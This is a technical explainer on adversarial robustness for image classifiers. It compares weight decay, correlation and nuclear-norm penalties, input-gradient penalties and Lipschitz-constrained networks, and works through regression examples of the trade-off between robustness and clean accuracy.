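In those experiments, Ghiasi and colleagues switched to ASAM, an optimiser that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. With an ordinary decay of 0.0005, AutoAttack accuracy was 22.6% and clean accuracy was 58.1%. Raising the decay to 0.00281 increased these to 26.4% and 62.2%, while adaptive decay reached 29.5% and 63.9%. Retuning the ordinary decay therefore achieved slightly more than half of adaptive decay's gain in AutoAttack accuracy.

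This makes small reported improvements hard to interpret. A new method may look a few points better only because its decay setting suits it, or because the baseline's setting was poor. Results also vary by chance. Ghiasi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 twice with the same ordinary decay of 0.00158 and got robust accuracies of 44.7% and 45.7%.

### Penalising correlations between weights

The generalisation bound in *S2O* depends on the size and rank of the weights, but the paper's training method penalises neither. It treats the weights as random variables and penalises correlations between them, because the bound is tighter when the weights vary independently.

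Computing the correlations directly would take terabytes of memory for a layer of 1,000 units, so the method uses a substitute:

1. Take the outputs of the units that feed the last layer, and average the product of each pair of outputs over a batch.
2. Invert the resulting matrix and rescale it so that every diagonal entry is 1.
3. Add the sum of the squared entries to the training loss.

The method does this for both the clean and the attacked images. If two units have an average squared output of 1 and an average product of 0.8, the off-diagonal entries are −0.8 and the penalty is 3.28. If the average product is zero, the penalty falls to its minimum of 2. Doubling all the outputs does not change the penalty, so S2O controls complexity without limiting a norm of the weights. The networks still used ordinary weight decay of 0.0005.

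The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255.

| S2O strength | Clean accuracy | PGD, training images | PGD, test images | AutoAttack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 62.3% | 52.8% | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 83.2% | 62.0% | 53.8% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 61.5% | 55.1% | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 83.4% | 60.3% | 54.6% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 82.9% | 59.4% | 54.2% | 46.5% |
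| 0.4 | 82.5% | 58.4% | 52.9% | 46.7% |

With a penalty strength of 0.3, the gap in PGD accuracy between training and test images narrowed from 9.6 to 5.1 points, as the theory predicts. But AutoAttack accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points across the strengths tested, and at 0.3 it was lower than without the penalty. On a wider network trained with TRADES and a method that also perturbs the weights, adding S2O raised PGD accuracy from 59.7% to 61.1% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 56.2% to 55.9%. Some of the improvement under PGD probably comes from the attack becoming less effective rather than the model becoming more robust.

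S2O did better in other settings. For DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 60.2% to 63.6% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. S2O adds about 20% to training time. The comparisons keep the baseline's weight decay fixed, so it is unclear how much of the gain a better decay setting would have provided.

### A nuclear norm on the outputs

Penalties can also act on the network's outputs instead of its weights. Sriramanan and colleagues use the nuclear norm this way to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. PGD training needs several passes through the network for each training step, so researchers have tried training on single-step attacks such as FGSM. This often leads to catastrophic overfitting, which is more sudden than robust overfitting. The network learns to resist the single-step attack, but its accuracy under PGD falls to nearly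 zero, often within a few epochs.

Nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT) compares the network's scores for each clean image with its scores for the attacked version. The differences for one batch form a matrix with a row per image and a column per class. The training loss is

loss on clean images + λ × nuclear norm of the matrix of differences

The attack maximises a similar expression in every other batch, and the plain classification loss in the rest.

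An earlier method from the same group penalised the squared L2 length of the differences in predicted probabilities. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that this smooths the network equally in all directions, which restricts it too much and reduces accuracy. The nuclear norm is computed over the whole batch, using a matrix in which each row holds the changes for one image. If an attack moves the scores of two images by (1, 0) and (1, 0), the matrix's L2 norm and nuclear norm are both 1.41. If the attack moves them by (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the L2 norm is the same but the nuclear norm is 2. An attack that maximises the nuclear norm therefore tends to push images towards many different wrong classes.

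Maximising the nuclear norm produced a stronger attack on an ordinary ResNet-18 than maximising the L2 norm. The network still classified about 5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the nuclear-norm attack, compared with about 20% under the L2-norm version. Sriramanan and colleagues report that versions of nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT), some of which also average the weights over training or use a two-step attack, beat PGD training and TRADES with much less computation. Part of this gain may come from better attacks during training, so the result isn't clean evidence that the penalty helps.

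Later work has found fast methods of this kind less dependable on harder data. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of single-step methods, including NuAT, on six datasets. Many that did well on CIFAR-10 lost much of their robustness on medical images, and some had no single set of hyperparameters that worked on both. The paper's own method, also called SORA, uses no norm penalty but varies the size of the attack step with the curvature of the loss, which stops the network from adapting to one fixed step. The paper reports that SORA matched or beat the other single-step methods in every setting, using the same hyperparameters throughout. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, its AutoAttack accuracy was 35.5%, while two other recent single-step methods stayed below 2%.

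### Penalising the input gradient

Training can also omit the attack altogether. A small L-infinity change of size epsilon can raise the loss by at most about epsilon times the L1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input, by the dual-norm argument for linear models. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, add this quantity to the training loss and train only on unaltered images. They tested this method on ImageNet with a Swin transformer, starting from pretrained weights.

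| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training (three-step PGD) | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy with 63% of the computation. The two methods were closer at smaller budgets, but the adversarial training targeted 4/255, and training it for a smaller budget might have widened the gap again.

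Roth and colleagues argued that penalising the input gradient can't protect well against iterative attacks, since it amounts to a single iteration of the power method. This limit probably depends on the type of network. Their theory concerns ReLU networks, whose gradient can jump as soon as the input crosses into another linear piece, so a small gradient at a training image is a poor guide to the gradients around it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this by replacing the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELUs, which are smooth. The penalty sharply reduced clean accuracy and barely improved robustness with ReLUs, but with GELUs both clean and robust accuracy were very close to those of adversarial training.

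This result is much stronger evidence for penalising sensitivity than for penalising weights. No weight penalty tested without adversarial training came close to it under AutoAttack.

### How large the gains are

Ghiasi and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 was 54.0%, from a WideResNet-32-10 trained with adaptive decay and ASAM. The best older method they compared it with reached 53.9%. The most robust model in *VanillaBench* reached 75.28%, 21 points higher than their result.

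More training data can make a larger difference. *S2O* lists a WideResNet-28-10 that reached 61.0% after training with a million extra images from a generative model. The same architecture reached 50.0% with adaptive decay and no extra data, although the two training methods also differ in other ways.

Extra data also reduces overfitting, so a norm penalty may help less when a model has it. Adding S2O to the model trained on generated images raised its AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 61.4%. This is a weak test, because the penalty applied only during five epochs of fine-tuning. Ghiasi and colleagues used no extra data, so it is unclear how much of their gain would remain in the larger training runs used for the most robust models.

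## How much clean accuracy does a norm constraint cost?

Norm penalties have raised clean accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others. Adaptive weight decay raised it on five of the six datasets Ghiasi and colleagues tested, while Langenberg and colleagues' strongest penalties lowered it by 6.4 points on Fashion-MNIST. A linear regression small enough to solve by hand shows why a norm penalty can reduce accuracy.

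### A regression example

Suppose each input coordinate is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The true weight vector has length 1, and the labels contain noise with variance 1. The model's weights are c times the true weights. The best predictor has c = 1, and an L2 penalty shrinks c towards 0.

The residual (the gap between prediction and label) is normal with variance

s² = 1 + (1 − c)²

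which is also the clean risk. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can shift the prediction by 0.5c, in whichever direction widens the residual. This turns a residual of size |e| into one of size |e| + 0.5c. The average of |e| is s × √(2/π), or about 0.8s, so squaring and averaging gives

adversarial risk = s² + 2 × 0.5 × c × s × √(2/π) + 0.25c²

| c | Clean risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
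| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.83 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Halving the weights raises the clean risk by 0.25 and lowers the adversarial risk by 0.29. The adversarial risk is lowest at c = 0.52, and shrinking the weights further raises both risks. At c = 0 the attack has no effect, but only because the model's output doesn't depend on its input.

The first gains in robustness add little to the clean risk, because the clean risk is flat around its minimum. Lowering c from 1 to 0.9 raises the clean risk by 0.01 and reduces the adversarial risk by 0.11. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the clean risk by 0.09 and reduces the adversarial risk by less than 0.01.

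### When the trade-off vanishes

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, use the same formula for any attack norm and any Gaussian inputs, with the attack budget times the dual norm of the weights in place of 0.5c. They ask how low the adversarial risk can go among linear models whose clean risk is within a set distance of the best possible. Up to a constant factor, the answer is the model that minimises

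excess clean risk + λ × (dual norm of the weights)²

If there is no limit on clean risk, λ is the square of the attack budget. If that value makes clean risk too high, λ has to be reduced until the excess clean risk just meets the limit. For L2 attacks, this is ridge regression.

In the example, λ = 0.25 gives c = 0.8 and an adversarial risk of 1.85, about 5% above the minimum. The constant factor is at most about 1.8, because the expression leaves out only the middle term of the adversarial risk, and that term is at most √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 times the sum of the other two.

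Dohmatob and Scetbon call the point where the limit stops binding the "free lunch" threshold. Accepting that much excess clean risk (0.04 in the example) gives the best robustness available, up to the constant factor. In an example this small, the constant factor hides the whole trade-off, since even the true weights come within 17% of the lowest adversarial risk. The theorem is more informative in high dimensions, where the gap can grow without bound.

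For L2 attacks, the gap depends on the norm of the true weights. Dohmatob and Scetbon study data in which the variance along the k-th direction falls as k^(−β) and the squared true weight falls as k^(−δ). If δ is above 1, the sum of the squared weights stays bounded as the number of directions grows, and the accurate model is also robust. If δ is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit, and accurate models are fragile even under tiny attacks.

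For example, with β = 2, δ = 0.5, a budget of 0.1 and no label noise, the lowest possible adversarial risk is about 0.03, ignoring constants, and the model that reaches it also has a clean risk of about 0.03. A model whose clean risk is a millionth of the signal's variance has an adversarial risk of about 1. More data would not help. In simulations, the adversarial risk of ordinary least squares approached that of the true weights as the sample grew, and the true weights were far from robust for δ of 1 or less. Unlike Hao and Zhang's fragile models, which had fitted noise, these models are fragile because they are close to the true weights.

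The loss of clean accuracy depends on which norm is constrained. Suppose there are a million coordinates with variance 1, the true weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the labels have no noise. The L1 norm of the weights is 14.4, so an L-infinity attack of size 0.1 shifts the prediction by 1.44, for an adversarial risk of 2.07. Keeping only the ten largest weights raises the clean risk by 0.10, about 6% of the signal's variance, and cuts the adversarial risk to 0.33. An L1 penalty removes small weights in roughly this way. An L2 penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor in this example, and the lowest adversarial risk it can reach is 1.61, barely better than the 1.64 from always predicting zero.

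### Is the conflict inherent?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some classification problems, no method can achieve robustness without losing clean accuracy. Their proof uses useful features that an attacker can flip. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the construction as many weakly correlated features that together give high accuracy, all of which a robust classifier has to ignore.

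For example, suppose one strong coordinate matches the label (1 or −1) 95% of the time, and another 10,000 weak coordinates are normal with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. The average of the weak coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. But an L-infinity attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.06 can move each mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the same classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

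A more sophisticated classifier can't avoid this. After the attack, an input whose strong coordinate is correct looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong coordinate is wrong. Such unaltered inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy classifies at least four fifths of them correctly. It therefore misclassifies at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that look like them, and its robust accuracy can't exceed 19%.

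A norm constraint can also lower clean accuracy without making the model robust. With the hinge loss, a strong L2 penalty turns the weights towards the difference between the class means. In this example, that puts most of the weight on the weak coordinates, and robust accuracy is below 1%. A strong L1 penalty instead keeps only the strong coordinate.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), however, found that in four datasets of real images, images from different classes were more than twice the attack budget apart, so the nearest-class classifier described earlier could be both accurate and robust on those images. The paper concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and attributes it to the limits of current training methods.

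Separation between classes in a finite dataset is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it seems. In the example with 10,000 weak coordinates, two inputs from different classes almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one coordinate, over 30 times the separation required. Any sample that someone could collect would look well separated, even though the trade-off is provable. A classifier that is perfect on a given test set exists, but building it would require knowing the test set. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* acknowledges that its measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. It says both should still be achievable on the test sets, because close pairs of images are too rare to appear there.

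The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a robust and accurate classifier can be learned from the available data. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers problems where a perfectly robust linear classifier exists. In these problems, the number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier grows with the number of coordinates, but the number needed to learn an accurate one doesn't. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class but even farther from the other images in its own class, so a nearest-neighbour classifier gets it wrong.

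More recent theory suggests a milder tradeoff between robustness and accuracy, at least for flexible models. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that the distance between robust classifiers and the Bayes classifier, the most accurate one possible, is at most of the order of ε or √ε. Here ε is the attack budget, and the rate depends on how smooth the Bayes classifier's boundary is. This limits how far the boundary moves, but the loss of accuracy also depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries.

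Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier results showing a conflict between clean accuracy and robustness for low-complexity model classes. A tight norm cap creates such a class, so their guarantee doesn't apply to it. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still calls the trade-off an inherent flaw of adversarial training, though it also cites theoretical work that casts doubt on this.

Current robust models do lose clean accuracy, whatever the cause. Bunzel compared adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same architecture. The average loss on CIFAR-10 was 7.9 points for L-infinity defences and 4.0 for L2 defences. It was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, though one robust ImageNet model was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The ordinary models' figures come from other publications with their own training recipes, so the gaps don't measure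 the effect of robustness alone.

### What a hard limit costs

The loss of clean accuracy comes from requiring margins large enough to guarantee a useful safe radius. Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself reduce clean accuracy, because the scores can be scaled down without changing any predictions.

*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports results for two CIFAR-10 networks, both designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The one trained with loss settings that favour accuracy reached 85% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy. The one trained with settings that favour robustness reached 71% clean accuracy and 47% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a safe radius at least as large as the budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy,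 whereas attacks give an upper bound.

The product of the layers' spectral norms usually overstates a network's sensitivity, which makes the certified radii smaller than necessary. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) reduced this problem with orthogonal convolutions, whose singular values all equal 1. Its networks left out batch normalisation and skip connections, which don't fit this design.

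On CIFAR-10, their larger network had a clean accuracy of 72.2% and a certified accuracy of 58.3% for an L2 budget of 36/255, or 0.14. Its accuracy under PGD was 64.1%, so its true robust accuracy should lie between 58.3% and 64.1%. Bunzel lists a clean accuracy of 93.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18, about 21 points higher, but the two networks differ in architecture as well as in the constraint. On MNIST, clean accuracy was still 98.7%, though only 56.4% of digits had a certificate at a budget of 1.58.

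Some of the loss in clean accuracy comes from how the limit is enforced. Dividing each layer by its spectral norm, with the same architecture and limit of 1, gave only 67.5% clean and 53.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues found that this method pushed many singular values to zero, which leaves much of the layer's capacity unused.

The limit needn't rule out useful functions. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, cites a proof that residual networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant. The proof doesn't show that training will find the function, but it means better designs may be possible.

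Later designs have recovered much of the lost accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet, which builds orthogonal layers more efficiently. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead move the weights directly along the set of orthogonal matrices during training. Their network replaces convolutions with simple shifts of features between neighbouring positions, which makes it practical to train much larger models. The table also includes AOL, a 2022 method that gives up clean accuracy to get larger certificates.

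| Network on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 72.2% | 58.3% | – |
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRO layers, with generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

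The last network nearly matches an ordinary ResNet-18 on clean images, but it is far larger and was trained on extra data. The best unconstrained models reach 99.5% clean accuracy. The guarantees are also modest, because even a radius of 108/255 (0.42) is below the standard L2 budget of 0.5. At 0.5, the adversarially trained models in Bunzel's comparison average 76.4% under AutoAttack. Loose certificates probably explain part of the gap between this 76.4% and the 55.8%.

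Hu and colleagues found that without extra training data, enlarging the network kept raising clean accuracy but eventually lowered certified accuracy, which they attribute to robust overfitting. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again.

The clearest evidence of how a larger guarantee affects clean accuracy comes from ImageNet, where Hu and colleagues trained the same two-billion-parameter architecture for two perturbation budgets. The model trained for a budget of 36/255 had 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. Training for a budget of 1 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points to 41.0%, with 22.4% certified accuracy.

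Certificates can be wrong if the software underestimates a norm. The usual way to compute a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the computed safe radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that exposed flaws in one certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier declared 98.42% of MNIST test images robust at a budget of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

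### Why a mild penalty can raise clean accuracy

In the first regression example, any shrinking raised the clean risk because the model started from the true weights. A real model has to estimate them, and its estimate contains noise. With 100 coordinates and 500 training examples, ordinary least squares adds an error with a squared length of about 0.25 to the true weights. Multiplying the estimate by c then gives

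clean risk = 1 + (1 − c)² + 0.25c²

The second term is the signal lost by shrinking, and the third is the estimation error that remains. Near c = 1, shrinking removes error faster than it loses signal. The table keeps the attack budget at 0.5 and assumes the error is perpendicular to the true weights, which is nearly true in high dimensions.

| c | Clean risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.56 |
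| 0.8 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.90 |
| 0.35 | 1.45 | 1.87 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

As c falls to 0.8, the penalty improves both clean and adversarial risk. Between 0.8 and about 0.35, it reduces clean accuracy but improves robustness, and below that it makes both worse. With more training data, the estimate has less error, so the range in which the penalty doesn't reduce clean accuracy gets narrower.

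Tanay and Griffin's digit classifiers behaved in much this way as the penalty increased, but deep networks may not. In Liang and Huang's experiments, the strongest weight decay raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy on all four networks, so choosing the decay by clean accuracy would have favoured some of the least robust models.

### Choosing the strength

The penalty strength therefore has to be chosen on attacked validation data. A sensible procedure would be:

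1. Fix the attack norm and budget, and set aside validation images that play no part in training.
2. Train models at several strengths, each about three times the last, and include a model with no penalty.
3. Measure each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack on the validation images.
4. Discard any strength that another one beats on both measures.
5. Choose among the rest, then measure the chosen model once on the test set.

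FGSM and short PGD runs are too weak for the third step. Small differences in accuracy mean little, because with 1,000 validation images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, and retraining with a different random seed adds more variation.

The final choice depends on how often attacks are likely. If a share q of inputs is under attack, the expected accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

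A penalty that lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises robust accuracy by six improves average accuracy once more than a quarter of inputs are attacks. In the first regression example, the best c is 0.52 if every input is attacked but 0.94 if only one in ten is. If a single successful attack would be a disaster, robust accuracy should get more weight than an average over inputs gives it.

With a hard Lipschitz limit, validation doesn't need an attack, because one pass through the network gives both the prediction and its safe radius. The strength is then set mainly in the loss. Brau and colleagues describe a common loss that subtracts an offset from the right class's score during training, typically √2 times the target radius if the Lipschitz constant is 1. For a radius of 0.5, the offset is 0.71, the same margin Li and colleagues required on CIFAR-10. Raising a second setting, the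 temperature, which smooths the loss, improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy further, so both settings need tuning on validation data.
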